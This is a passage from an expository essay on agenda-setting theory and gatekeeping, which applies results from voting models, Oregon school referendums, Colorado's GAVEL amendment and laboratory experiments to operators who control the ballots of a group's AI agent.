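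The operator doesn't need three separate steps. It could propose the refund minus the fee in the first vote, and Eli and Farah would accept, because rejecting it would lead to the roof. If there were only two votes, however, the operator would have to move gradually, proposing the reserve fund first to get the roof. If it proposed the roof immediately, Dana and Eli would vote it down, because they would expect the fee to follow.

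### When the agenda setter gets its way

The operator succeeds because it can always find a next step that a majority will accept. Ali and colleagues call a choice manipulable if, for every option other than the agenda setter's favourite, there is another option that both the agenda setter and a majority prefer to it. They prove that if the number of options is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two, the agenda setter gets its favourite from every default exactly when the choice is manipulable. It needs at most one fewer vote than there are options, so three votes are enough for four options. When options vary continuously, as amounts of money do, it can get as close to its favourite as it likes with enough votes.

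If the choice is not manipulable, the agenda setter can get stuck. Suppose the neighbours' roof starts to leak, and a majority prefers repairing it to each of the other options. Starting from the full refund, the operator can get the roof repaired and earn its commission, but a majority will then reject any proposal the operator likes better.

The agenda setter might then do better with a binding announcement. Ali and colleagues give an example in which it could get its favourite option by announcing an agenda that leaves out its second choice and threatens the voters with something worse. Without a binding announcement, the voters reject the favourite because they know that the agenda setter will then propose its second choice.

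With three or more scales, almost every choice is manipulable if the voters and the agenda setter all judge plans by their distance from their own favourites. A choice is manipulable if, for every set of three scales, no four of these favourites lie on the same plane. The proof starts from any plan other than the agenda setter's favourite and draws an arrow from it to that favourite. A small step at right angles to the arrow leaves the agenda setter almost as well off. With three scales, such a step can go in any direction across a plane, and a majority of voters would welcome a step in at least one of those directions. The agenda setter proposes a step in that direction, tilted slightly towards its own favourite. If the tilt is small enough, both the majority and the agenda setter gain.

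An agenda setter that can adapt and has enough votes can lead strategic voters to its own favourite, even if the voters nearly agree with one another and the agenda setter wants something very different. On an amendment agenda announced in advance, the same voters would stay close to the default.

Two scales are not always enough when voters look ahead, although they are enough for McKelvey's theorem about sincere voters. With two scales, only two directions are at right angles to the arrow, and there may be no majority for either. The agenda setter can never manipulate the choice if its favourite lies outside the area that the voters' favourites enclose. Such an agenda setter can gain by adding a third issue to the ballot. The neighbours' operator, for example, could combine the hours on the building and on correspondence with a rule on how long the agent stores members' messages. This could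 help the operator even if the current storage rule already suits it.

Any choice also becomes manipulable once proposals can transfer money, or anything else that everyone wants and the agenda setter can divide up. As long as one voter has something left to lose, the agenda setter can take some of it and make everyone else better off, itself included. Three rounds of voting are enough for the agenda setter to get its way under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority. If a proposal needs *q* of *n* votes, the agenda setter needs at most *n*/(*n* − *q*) rounds, rounded up. In an association of 100 members that requires 80 votes, it would need at most five. The result does not apply if any single voter has a veto.

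The three users who share 100 hours of an agent's time show how this works. With sincere voting, the agenda setter needed five votes to take 97 hours. With strategic voting, it can take all 100 in three:

| Division | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Agenda setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| First proposal | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| Second | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

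Users 1 and 3 vote for all three proposals, though this means User 3 gives up 40 hours. At each vote they can see that they will end up with nothing whether the proposal passes or fails, so they have no reason to oppose it.

This prediction depends on how people vote when they are indifferent. Ali and colleagues assume that each voter breaks a given tie the same way every time, though not necessarily in the agenda setter's favour. If users 1 and 3 instead voted no in the first round and yes in the last two, user 2 would keep 30 hours. The model also leaves out anger, which might lead real users to vote no if they saw that they were about to lose everything.

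Changing the voting format doesn't help the neighbours once the operator can adapt. Ali and colleagues show that the outcome is the same whether each winner becomes the new default, the first successful proposal ends the voting, or the agenda setter can ask members to stop at the current default. They find exceptions when the rules treat options differently. For example, if a vote for the roof were always provisional and a vote for any other option always final, the operator would get only the reserve fund, however many times it called a vote.

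Ali and colleagues link their theorem to evidence that chairs of US congressional committees have disproportionate influence on policy, and that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural authority. This evidence is consistent with the theorem, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, such as gatekeeping by the chairs.

### When members can propose too

The obvious remedy is to let the neighbours make proposals themselves. Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2006), in *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making*, studied groups in which several members propose in turn and each successful proposal becomes the new default. If there is a Condorcet winner, it prevails when at least a majority of members can propose, or when it is the favourite of at least one member who can propose.

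Opening up the agenda can backfire when members compete for projects that benefit only themselves. Suppose five neighbours each want the agent to arrange a different repair. Each repair is worth €500 to the neighbour who wants it and costs each of the five about €100. A proposal can combine any of the repairs, and the default is to do nothing.

If only one neighbour can make a proposal, she proposes her own repair and those of two others, which gives her the three votes she needs. Those three gain about €200 each, and the other two lose about €300 each. If all five can propose in a known order, the agent arranges only the repair that the last proposer wants. The last proposer gains about €400, and the other four each end up about €100 worse off than if the group had never met.

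This happens because the last proposer will always include her own repair and never needs to include more than two others, so at least two neighbours can expect to pay without getting anything. In earlier rounds they side with the last proposer to cut the other repairs and lower their own costs, and together the three are a majority. Bernheim and colleagues point out that a reform letting more members propose can concentrate power in one person this way.

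Even in a large group, the last proposer can get their way after only a few rounds. Suppose 101 members take turns proposing in a random order that everyone knows in advance, nobody proposes twice in a row, and no repair costs as much as any two others combined. Bernheim and colleagues' formula implies that the last of three proposers gets exactly what they want in at least 99.5% of possible orders. With two proposers, the guaranteed share is just under half. The last proposer can lose this power if members learn who is proposing only when each round begins and the voting ends without warning.

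### How closely an AI agent fits the assumptions

These theorems are about idealised committees and legislatures, so applying them to a group's AI agent is an inference. An operator with a record of its users' past votes would come closest to Ali and colleagues' assumptions when issues are linked and the decision has a fixed date. Whether there is a single proposer depends on the platform's rules. The record would only partly reveal users' preferences, and human voters would not reason as perfectly as the model requires.

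An agent that pays bills, books contractors and answers letters deals with more than three issues and has money and working time to divide. Those conditions are enough to let an operator manipulate most choices, if the operator can combine issues in one proposal. The operator would be less able to do this if members voted on each issue separately.

**A fixed deadline.** The agenda setter has much less power if voting can continue indefinitely. The neighbours have to allocate their surplus by the end of the year, and an online platform could easily hold three votes in the last week. A standing directive, such as "always hire the cheapest roofer", has no deadline, so the operator might create one, for instance by tying the directive to a discount that expires on Friday.

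An operator also usually stays in place after the deadline. Dahm and Glazer (2012) model a legislature in which the same agenda setter serves for two periods. Legislators approve a first proposal that benefits few or none of them because supporting it preserves their chance of a share in the second period. An operator that records who voted for its proposals would know whom to reward.

The assumption of a single proposer holds if only the operator, or a model it instructs, can put directives to a vote. If the neighbours can also propose directives, one of them could use the last vote to bring back the full refund, though an operator that schedules the votes might reserve the last proposal for itself.

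The theorem also assumes an agenda setter with a stable ranking of the options. A model that drafts each ballot from members' latest messages may not have one, and without one its successive proposals need not move toward any particular outcome. An operator could supply a ranking by instructing the model to favour options that earn the operator a commission.

**Known preferences.** From past votes, the operator could learn a good deal about users' preferences on questions that come up repeatedly, but less about new ones. The operator could also be misled if users vote strategically. In the three-vote example, Farah votes for the reserve fund against the full refund and Dana votes against the roof, although each prefers the option they vote against. Software that treated these votes as sincere would get both preferences wrong. If users do vote sincerely, the record is more reliable and an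 operator can use McKelvey's method.

The model also requires the neighbours to know each other's rankings and the operator's, because otherwise they can't predict where a vote will lead. On most platforms the operator would probably know far more than any user. The effects of a directive are also uncertain. In *Agenda Control under Policy Uncertainty*, Callander and McCarty (2023) model legislators who learn about policies over time and renegotiate. They find that a long series of bargains leads towards the same result as a single one. If this applies to directives with uncertain effects, holding more votes may gain the operator little.

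Few people would work through a table of defaults before voting on a surplus, and fewer would trust their neighbours to do the same. Ali and colleagues find the same outcome whether voters look all the way ahead or not at all, but they suspect that if voters look only part of the way ahead, the outcome depends on how they reason and how much they differ.

The neighbours' example supports that suspicion. Suppose only Dana looks ahead, and she knows the others vote sincerely. She helps to pass the reserve fund, then votes against the roof in the second vote, so it fails. With one vote left, the operator has no better option than to propose the roof again. Dana now votes for it and gets her favourite. If only Eli looks ahead, he also gets his favourite, by voting against the reserve fund until the last vote and then accepting it. If only Farah looks ahead, the operator still gets its fee.

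One strategic voter can therefore be enough to deny the operator its fee, but when all three voters are strategic, the operator still collects it. This matters if software votes for users, as it could on a platform like Habermolt. The software could do the backward induction that people find difficult, but if it did this for all three neighbours without helping them agree to refuse together, the operator would collect its fee again.

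## Take-it-or-leave-it proposals and the choice of default

So far, the operator has relied mainly on a series of votes or on linked issues. It can also gain from a single vote on a single number, even though no majority cycle is possible there. This requires that only the operator can make a proposal and that members can only vote yes or no.

A residents' association has an agent that buys supplies. Members vote on how much the agent may spend each month without asking. Each member likes a limit less the further it is from their favourite, equally in both directions. The median member's favourite, and therefore the Condorcet winner, is €50. The operator earns a commission on purchases and would like €100. If members reject the operator's proposal, the limit will be €20.

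The default of €20 is €30 below the €50 limit the median member wants, so this member will accept anything up to €80, which is €30 above it. Everyone who wants a higher limit than the median member also prefers €80 to €20, and with the median member they form a majority. The operator proposes €80 and wins, and the members never vote on €50.

This is a version of a model that Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, developed for public budgets. Call the median member's favourite *m*, the default *q* and the agenda setter's favourite *s*. If *q* is below *m* and *s* is above it, the agenda setter proposes

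the smaller of *s* and 2*m* − *q*

where 2*m* − *q* is the mirror image of the default on the other side of the median. The model assumes that an indifferent voter votes yes. Otherwise the operator would have to ask for a cent less.

| Default | Limit that passes | Median member's distance from €50 |
|---|---|---|
| €40 | €60 | €10 |
| €20 | €80 | €30 |
| €0 | €100 | €50 |

The operator gets more as the default gets worse. In every row, the median member ends up exactly as far from €50 as the default would have left them, so they gain nothing from the right to refuse.

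If the default lies between *m* and *s*, at €70 for example, the limit doesn't change. A majority would reject anything higher, and the operator won't propose anything lower. Members can't choose €50 because the operator can keep it off the ballot.

Romer and Rosenthal concluded that most voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking them, a result they called "seemingly perverse". An association that forbids its agent to spend anything without approval has a default of €0 and ends up with a limit of €100. If it let the agent spend €40 without a vote, it would end up with a limit of €60. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal warned against zero-base budgeting, a reform that makes each programme justify its whole budget afresh. The reform was meant to cut waste, but it could strengthen the agencies that propose budgets for services nobody wants to lose.

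Their original agenda setter wants the largest budget that will pass. Voters' preferences need not be symmetric, so the deciding voter is not always the median one. In their example, a highway department asks three voters to pay for a new bridge to replace an old one. The worse the old bridge is, the more spending they will approve. If it is bad enough, the department can win approval for a bridge so expensive that all three would prefer a cheaper one.

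The default matters less if the operator can combine several issues and hold enough votes, as Ali and colleagues showed.

### What the agent does after a no

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law fixes the default and the agenda setter can't change it. An AI agent's operator may write both the proposal and the standing instructions that serve as the default, which gives the operator more power than the agenda setter has in the model.

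One possible default is that the agent stops and pays no bills until members approve a limit. A stopped agent is like the worn-out bridge, because members who depend on it would accept almost any limit to get it working again. This default therefore gives the operator its strongest threat, even though "no action without approval" sounds cautious. The threat is weaker if members can easily pay the bills themselves for a month.

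If the agent instead carries on as before, the default is the last limit that members approved. The operator can no longer threaten members with a shutdown, but it keeps any increase they have already approved. Once members have accepted €80 to avoid €20, the default is €80, and the operator has no reason to propose a reduction. If prices rise and the median member comes to want €90, the operator can get €100 approved. The limit will come down only if someone other than the operator may make proposals.

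The operator could also let the model decide. If the model's instructions favour spending, it may choose €100 by itself, so the operator doesn't need a vote. Even an unbiased model can help the operator if members can't predict what it will do. Suppose it is equally likely to set the limit at €0 or €100. The average is €50, the median member's favourite, but either result would be €50 away from that, so the member loses nothing by accepting a certain €100.

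Members would do best with a default close to the median member's favourite, because hardly any other proposal could then pass. They would have to choose this default before the operator makes its proposal. If only the operator can propose defaults, they face the same problem when choosing one.

An agenda setter who can pay voters could use payments to win votes that would otherwise require a more moderate proposal. *Mechanism Design by a Politician* (2024) applies an agenda-setter model to organisations run on a blockchain, where the founding foundation or the core developers make the proposals. The program that carries out an upgrade can also send payments to particular members, so the proposers could use it to buy votes.

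### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon offered a good test of the model because an old formula set the default in its school budget referendums. The default was the amount a school district could raise without a vote, and voters had to approve anything above it every year. In Romer and Rosenthal's simplified version of the formula, the default started from a base tied to the district's spending in 1916 and grew by 6% a year. That meant about 25-fold growth by 1971, except in the many districts where the base, and therefore the default, was zero. Some schools closed for months after voters rejected a budget.

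Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 school districts that voted in 1971 and estimated that schools needed about $211 per student to open. Districts proposed budgets about 14% higher where voters perceived the default as just below that amount than where they perceived it as just above. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 25%, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

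Voters' ignorance of state aid seems to have mattered more than the default. The state gave districts an average of $229 per student, but voters behaved as if this money did not exist. It therefore went into extra spending rather than lower local taxes, and raised proposed budgets by roughly 30%. The average grant alone was enough to open the schools, so voters who knew about it would have had less to fear from rejecting a budget. An agent's operator could benefit in the same way if members wrongly believed that rejecting a proposal would stop the agent.

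Other results fit the simple formula badly. Among districts that could open their schools without a vote, the formula predicts lower proposals where the default is higher, but Ladha and colleagues found that a 10% higher default went with proposals about 2% higher. Romer and Rosenthal's broader theory allows for either direction when turnout is uncertain, so this finding neither refutes nor supports it.

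An agenda setter who knew the voters' preferences perfectly would also win every referendum, though narrowly. But voters rejected the first proposal in 42 of the 111 districts. Twenty-five of those districts passed a budget on the second attempt, 13 on the third and four on the fourth.

Surprisingly, most districts cut their proposals little or not at all after voters rejected them. Of the 42, sixteen proposed the same amount again, three asked for more, and only ten cut their proposal by more than 2%. They may have expected different people to vote the next time. Ladha and colleagues cite a survey from Michigan, where a rejected school budget passed unchanged after turnout rose among women with school-age children. A district can win a second vote without conceding anything if the threat of a shutdown brings out the people it would hurt most.

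Districts with low and high defaults may have differed in other ways, so a change in the law is more convincing evidence. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon had a "safety net" that set the default at no less than the previous year's spending in dollars. *The twilight of the setter?* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) found that the safety net sharply limited districts' ability to use the default as a threat to win approval for large budgets. This is the closest real-world parallel to switching an agent's default from "stop" to "carry on as before", though it is not an independent check, because Romer and Rosenthal created the original model.

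### What voters accept in the laboratory

In laboratory votes, agenda setters usually get less than theory predicts. In *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*, Eavey and Miller (1983) tested the economist William Niskanen's idea that an agency with a monopoly on proposals can impose its favourite among the options that voters prefer to the default. They found that the monopoly let the agenda setter bargain with the voters but not impose its favourite.

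Fairness is one possible reason. In an earlier experiment by Isaac and Plott, three-person committees with an agenda setter chose the option that theory predicted, but that option also gave everyone a reasonable payoff. Eavey and Miller designed a game in which the fair option and the predicted one were different. Committees chose the fair option eight times out of ten and the predicted one twice.

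Salant and Goodstein (1990) argued that people may ignore small differences in what they earn, in which case both options are stable and fairness need not explain the result. This would still be a problem for an operator that follows the formula, because its best proposal leaves the median member almost indifferent. A member who doesn't care about a few cents might vote either way.

*Sources of Bureaucratic Influence* (Altfeld and Miller, 1984) compared control of the agenda with control of information. Either was enough for an outsider to move a committee away from the option that would otherwise have won a majority. Having both did not necessarily give the outsider more influence than having one, apparently because agenda control makes the relationship combative, which probably makes the committee less willing to trust the outsider as an expert.

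The default also affects what people think they deserve. In *Self-Interest, Inequality, and Entitlement in Majoritarian Decision-Making*, Diermeier and Gailmard (2006) had one of three players propose how to split a sum of money, with a majority needed to accept. If the proposal failed, each player received a known default amount, and the researchers varied the proposer's amount. A purely selfish voter would consider only their own. Neither self-interest nor two theories based on equality explained the results, but players reacted strongly to the default amounts, as if each person were entitled to theirs. An operator might therefore find it easier to defend a commission that it already collects by default than to introduce one.

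Software voters may follow the theory more closely. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali 2026), copies of a language model represented three groups, each instructed to get the best payoff for its own group. One copy chose the only proposal, and all three voted on it. In games where the groups' interests conflicted, copies of GPT-4.1 voting by majority rule passed 15 of 24 proposals, and each of the 15 left one group worse off than the default would have.

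Another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, played 60 games in which a single no vote brought in the default. It voted exactly as self-interest predicts but made poor proposals. In one game, the default paid the three groups 41, 42 and 42 points. The second group's representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer, who represented the first group, instead offered 77, 33 and 71. The second representative voted no, and everyone got the default. The proposer had overlooked a plan worth 57, 47 and 50, which was better for the first group than the requested plan and better for all three than the default.

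Without help, the proposer chose a plan that benefited everyone in only six of the 60 games. When it could see how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31, about what a random choice among the four plans would achieve. A model that sets the agenda can therefore have a lot of formal power and still use it badly, leaving both the voters and its own group worse off than they could have been. These models had a short list of plans with known payoffs, but real directives rarely come with either.

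### When the operator has to guess

If the operator knows what members want, a second attempt changes nothing in the spending example, because members who reject €80 will face €80 again. If the operator is unsure, a no might be a sign that it has asked for too much, so members have a reason to refuse even a proposal they prefer to the default. *Sequential referenda with sophisticated voters* (Rosenthal and Zame, 2022) extends the 1978 model to this situation, assuming that voters expect a second proposal and that the agenda setter takes this into account.

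Refusing does not always help. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) studies an agenda setter who can keep proposing until something passes. Suppose the default is €0 and the operator, which still wants €100, doesn't know whether the median member's favourite amount is €40 or €60. If it knew, it could get €80 from a €40 group and €100 from a €60 group. But if it asks for €100 first, a €60 group will refuse because it expects an offer of €80 next. The operator can't credibly promise to hold out for €100, so it gets €80 from either group.

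The operator can do better by first proposing just under €20. A €40 group accepts because it expects the next proposal to be €100, which is worse for it than the default. A €60 group refuses because €100 is slightly closer to €60 than the first proposal is. The operator then knows that the group prefers €60 and has no reason to propose less than €100. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner call this approach leapfrogging. It is worthwhile if the operator thinks a €60 group is more than 75% likely and neither side minds waiting.

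In other equilibria, or stable patterns of behaviour, the agenda setter starts with high demands but quickly gives in, so the median voter gets roughly what they want unless their preferred outcome is extreme. The theory doesn't determine which pattern a group will end up in, and much depends on what members and the operator expect of each other.

Counter-offers weaken the agenda setter more directly. *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (Miller and Moe) shows that an agency that wants the largest possible budget won't necessarily get an oversized one if the legislature can bargain back. Members of a large association are in a weaker position than a legislature because they can't easily agree on a counter-offer or on who should deliver it. A rival proposer won't necessarily solve the problem either. *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control* (Eavey 1987) found in three-person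 committee experiments that simply adding a second agency with the same functions was not enough.

The operator has a different problem if members can't judge its proposals. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a proposer who privately knows which options are available and picks one, which then needs approval from someone who often can't tell whether it is any good. In the main example, there are eight options, which on average benefit both sides, and a one in four chance that the approver can evaluate the proposal. The proposer offers something good for both sides about 84% of the time, but an approver who can't evaluate the proposal accepts it only 17% of the time, because the proposer might have picked the option that suits only itself. Overall, about a third of proposals pass. Both sides would do better if the proposer let the option be chosen at random, which would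 raise the proposer's average gain by around 55%.

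## Deciding which options reach a vote

When the operator likes the default, it doesn't need a clever proposal. It can simply hold no vote.

Suppose the residents' association no longer lets the operator make take-it-or-leave-it proposals. Members can now amend anything on the ballot, so any vote on the monthly spending limit ends at €50, the limit the median member prefers. But the operator, which wants €100, still decides whether to hold a vote, and it does so only if €50 is closer to €100 than the default limit is.

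| Default | Default's distance from €100 | Operator's decision | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | €80 | Holds a vote | €50 |
| €60 | €40 | Blocks it | €60 |
| €80 | €20 | Blocks it | €80 |
| €120 | €20 | Blocks it | €120 |
| €160 | €60 | Holds a vote | €50 |

The operator blocks every vote when the default is between €50 and €150. If the median member's favourite is *m* and the gatekeeper's is *s*, this blocked zone runs from *m* to 2*s* − *m*, which is twice the distance between the two favourites. An operator that wanted €60 would block votes only when the default was between €50 and €70.

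Gatekeeping alone can preserve a high limit but can't create one. From a default of €20, the operator could get €80 with a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, but with gatekeeping alone it gets only €50.

If every member wants less than €100, the members and the operator all prefer €100 to €120. The operator still blocks the vote, leaving €120 in place, because members would amend a proposal of €100 down to €50. Both sides would gain if members could commit to voting on €100 without amendments.

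A gatekeeper only has to guess which option would win a vote and decide whether it prefers the default. This is much less than the agenda setter in McKelvey's theorem has to do, which is to find a path through a series of votes and win a majority in each. Members can't counter a gatekeeper by voting strategically, because they don't get to vote on an option it blocks.

### Bills that never come up

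Gatekeeping is hard to study because a blocked proposal leaves no votes to count. *Comparing Leviathans* (Shor and Kistner, 2023) covers about a million bills that US state legislators introduced between 2011 and 2023. The median bill died without a vote. Many such bills may have had no chance of passing anyway, so we can't tell from their number how much legislative leaders blocked.

The political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins looked for evidence of gatekeeping in the bills that passed. They argued in *Legislative Leviathan* (1993) and *Setting the Agenda* (2005) that the majority party in the US House of Representatives works as a cartel. Its leaders use their control of the committees and the schedule to block votes on bills that most of the party opposes. If this is right, bills should hardly ever pass when most of the majority party votes against them. Political scientists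 call such a defeat a roll, and the share of votes that end in one is the party's roll rate.

Cox and McCubbins's theory predicts a roll rate of zero for the majority party. Shor and Kistner put the actual rate below 0.5% of final votes on bills in Congress between 2013 and 2021.

Keith Krehbiel, also a political scientist, argued instead that members of a party vote alike because they want similar things, and that the majority party seldom loses because it has more members. In 2007 Krehbiel calculated roll rates for a legislature where parties had no power and found that the majority party could still have the lower rate.

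A small example shows why. Seven legislators have favourite spending limits of €10, €20, €30, €50, €60, €70 and €80, and the four who want the highest limits form the majority party. Nobody controls the agenda, so every vote moves the limit to €50. Most of the minority party opposes the move whenever the default is below €50. Most of the majority party (at least three of its four members) opposes it only when the default is between €50 and €70. If every default from €0 to €100 is equally likely, the minority party suffers a roll in half the votes and the majority party in a fifth.

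A gap between the two parties' roll rates therefore does not prove gatekeeping. A majority roll rate near zero is harder to explain without gatekeeping, but it could still occur if earlier votes left few defaults in the range where the majority party would lose.

Matsusaka (2025) gives Krehbiel some support. It found that legislators mostly vote according to their own ideology, and it found only suggestive evidence that party pressure changes their votes. But leaders who keep a bill off the floor don't have to pressure anyone to vote against it. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need cases where the rules differ but the legislators are the same.

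### Colorado gives every bill a vote

Until 1989, for example, the chair of a legislative committee in Colorado could kill a bill by never scheduling a hearing, a practice known as the pocket veto. A separate Rules Committee could stop bills that had survived. Wayne Knox, a Democrat who spent 32 years in the state House, mostly in the minority, recalled in CPR News' *Want A Congress That Gets It Done?* (2019) that a chair with a bill could "put it in his desk and forget about it".

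Knox and a coalition of 23 groups proposed a constitutional amendment, GAVEL ("Give A Vote to Every Legislator"). Knox first asked the legislature to put it on the ballot, but a committee rejected the request along party lines. The coalition then collected signatures to bypass the legislature, and Colorado's voters approved the amendment in November 1988 by 44 percentage points. If the coalition had not had the right to collect signatures, the people whose power the amendment limited could have kept it from the voters.

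The amendment abolished the House Rules Committee and barred parties from binding their members' votes in advance. It also requires a committee to consider every bill on its merits and vote on it (King, 2026, *Historical Information on Specific Legislative Rules and Constitutional Provisions*). The guarantee covers only the committee vote, so a bill can still fail before the whole chamber considers it.

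Cox, Kousser and McCubbins (2010), in *Party Power or Preferences?*, used GAVEL to test whether control of the agenda matters when legislators' preferences stay the same. Republicans held the majority in the Colorado House before and after it, and most of the members were the same. According to Hamm (2019), in *An Assessment of State-Legislative Research*, once the majority party lost control of the agenda, more bills passed over the opposition of most of its members, and the legislation that passed moved to the left. The political scientists Mike Binder and Vlad Kogan also compared votes before and after GAVEL. Binder told CPR News that the majority party lost some votes to coalitions of moderate Republicans and most Democrats.

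Krehbiel's explanation doesn't predict this, because if shared preferences alone had kept the majority party from losing, new rules would have made little difference. Still, this is one change in one state, and something else may have shifted Colorado politics at the same time.

Cox and colleagues therefore added a comparison from California that doesn't depend on timing. In the State Assembly, the majority party's leaders use an arrangement called the Suspense File to control which bills leave the fiscal committees, but they have less control over other bills. The same legislators vote on both kinds in the same years. Hamm reports that the minority party suffered significantly more rolls on the bills the leaders controlled. This comparison also has a weakness, because bills that cost money might divide the parties more anyway, but the Colorado comparison doesn't share it. Together, the two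 results make a good case that control of the agenda changes what passes.

Colorado's leaders recovered some of their power because they still decided who sat on each committee and which committee received each bill. According to CPR News, they set up "kill committees" of loyal members from safe districts and sent them the bills they wanted defeated. Unlike a bill left in a desk drawer, these bills get a hearing and a recorded vote, but they don't become law. An association that guaranteed a vote on every proposed directive could face the same problem if the operator chose which members voted on which proposals.

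Honouring the guarantee also takes time. Colorado lets each of its 100 legislators introduce only five bills in a regular session, with some exceptions. A model that drafts directives for members could produce thousands, more than any association could vote on.

### Other states, other parties

Comparisons across states cover far more legislatures but can't hold preferences fixed as well. Sarah Anzia and Molly Jackman (2013) surveyed legislative clerks about the rules of the state chambers and matched their answers to votes from the 1999–2000 session. According to Hamm, majority parties had significantly fewer rolls where their leaders could block bills in committee and on the way from committee to the floor. But states with such rules may also differ in other ways, including how united their parties are.

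*Stalemate in the States* (Crosson 2019) examined how much policy changed between 1995 and 2014, rather than who lost votes. A party leader who controls the calendar adds a blocked zone like the one in the spending example, so more defaults should survive. Crosson measured change by the number of bills passed and by how far states complied with the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 national health insurance law. Policy changed less where party leaders could keep bills off the calendar, even among states with similar levels of polarisation. This addresses part of Krehbiel's objection, because differences in how far apart legislators stand can't easily explain the result.

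In Shor and Kistner's data on state legislatures, Republican majorities had an average roll rate of 1.6%, compared with 0.4% for Democratic ones. The difference often appears within a single chamber, where the rules seldom change. In the New Hampshire House, the rate was 4.5% under a Republican majority, fell to 0.9% when Democrats took over for 2013–14, and rose to 20% when Republicans returned. In Colorado, where GAVEL binds both parties, Republican majorities were rolled more than ten times as often as Democratic ones.

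Fixed rules can't explain such swings, so preferences and the way leaders use their powers must matter too. Republican majorities lost more often when they were more divided. Bills with only minority-party sponsors were also much more likely to pass over the opposition of a Republican majority (5.8%) than a Democratic one (1.2%). Shor and Kistner found no satisfactory explanation for this difference between the parties. These results suggest that a guaranteed vote helps the minority only if some members of the majority are willing to vote against their party.

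### What the gatekeeper's seat is worth

Another way to answer Krehbiel is to follow the same person into and out of a powerful position. Berry and Fowler, in *The power of committee chairs*, start with a pattern that seems to show the value of a committee seat. In the 110th and 111th Congresses (January 2007 to January 2011), senators on the Appropriations Committee, which allocates federal spending, secured twice as much money for specific local projects as other senators.

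But senators who joined the committee were already securing just as much money before they joined. Berry and Fowler compared the same people before and after and found no sign that an ordinary seat brought in more. Chairing an Appropriations subcommittee did, at least within the subcommittee's own area.

A follow-up, *Congressional committees, legislative influence, and the hegemony of chairs* (Berry and Fowler, 2018), applied the same method to members' success in moving their own bills, to campaign donations and to the fees of lobbyists who had once worked for them. Ordinary seats again made little difference, while becoming a chair brought a significant increase in influence. Since the person is the same before and after, a chair's talent or ideology can't easily explain the change. But chairs also hire staff and run meetings, and the design can't separate the effects of these powers from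 those of gatekeeping.

If an association forms a committee to shorten its list of directives, giving every faction a seat may protect members less than it seems to, because whoever schedules the committee's business could still have most of the influence.

Donors seem to value the same positions. Most research finds that donations have little effect on how legislators vote, so it is puzzling that companies give so much. *When Are Agenda Setters Valuable?* (Fouirnaies, 2017) proposes that companies are trying to influence what reaches a vote. The study compares the change in each legislator's donations from industry after a promotion with the trend among colleagues in the same chamber, using more than 45,000 observations of state legislators between 1988 and 2012.

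Becoming a party leader raised these donations by about 46%, and becoming a committee chair by about 21%. The average legislator received 1.34% of the industry money in the chamber, and becoming Speaker or president of the chamber added another 1.75 percentage points. Companies favoured the chairs of committees that regulated their business and chairs with important procedural powers, such as those of rules committees. They cared little about other chairs.

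Donations show what companies expect to get from agenda setters, but not whether they get it. A roofing firm that wanted the neighbours' surplus might still have the same expectation, and offer a commission to whoever shortlists the options instead of trying to persuade the voters.

### A blocked bill that passed 427 to 1

Members of the US House can force a vote on a blocked bill with a discharge petition, which needs the signatures of a majority of the House. In 2018, moderate Republicans and Democrats came within two signatures of forcing votes on immigration bills. CPR News reports that Speaker Paul Ryan persuaded key members not to sign by offering votes on two other immigration bills, so he still chose which bills reached a vote. Both bills failed.

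In 2025, Thomas Massie, a Republican, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat, used a petition to force a House vote on a bill to make the Justice Department release its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Republican leaders resisted a vote, and only four Republicans signed, but on 12 November the petition received the 218th signature it needed. Six days later, the House passed the bill by 427 votes to 1.

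Some of the 427 members who voted for the bill may have preferred no vote to a public choice between their leaders and their constituents. President Trump had opposed the effort, but two days before the vote, when the bill already looked certain to pass, he told Republicans to support it.

The case also shows that roll rates don't capture gatekeeping that spares members an awkward vote. Most Republicans voted for the bill, so its passage doesn't count as a roll, even though their leaders had tried to keep it off the floor. A group that judged its agent's operator only by the votes it held would also miss this kind of gatekeeping.

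### How Botto fills its ballot

Software can control which options reach a vote without any intent to produce a particular result. Botto, an AI artist that token holders steer by voting, produces up to 70,000 images a week. According to Botto's documentation, a program called the taste model chooses 350 of them for the ballot, as few as one in 200. By January 2025, Botto had made more than four million images that voters had never seen.

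The filter has become much more selective. When Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein described the system in *Botto* in 2022, it made 4,000 images a week and showed voters about one in eleven. Voters still receive 350 new images a week, so their task looks the same, but the software now does far more of the selecting.

Members see two images at a time and put voting points on the one they prefer. These votes shape later selections in two ways. Botto reuses features of the text prompts that led to popular images, and the taste model learns to predict how members will vote. According to Botto's own explanation, if an image with flowers does well, more floral words go into the prompts and more floral images pass the filter. Members then vote on a more floral set of images, and those votes influence the next selection.

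The weakness of this loop is that members can vote only on images that pass the filter. If the taste model wrongly predicts that members would dislike a certain kind of image, it rejects those images, and members cannot correct the mistake by voting for them.

Botto's designers anticipated some of this. They make the software include images unlike those it has shown before, and the taste model doesn't pick only the images with the highest predicted scores. Since January 2025, Botto has also used random images from its archive as raw material for new ones. These measures give unfamiliar styles a chance to appear, but the software still determines which ones do and how often.

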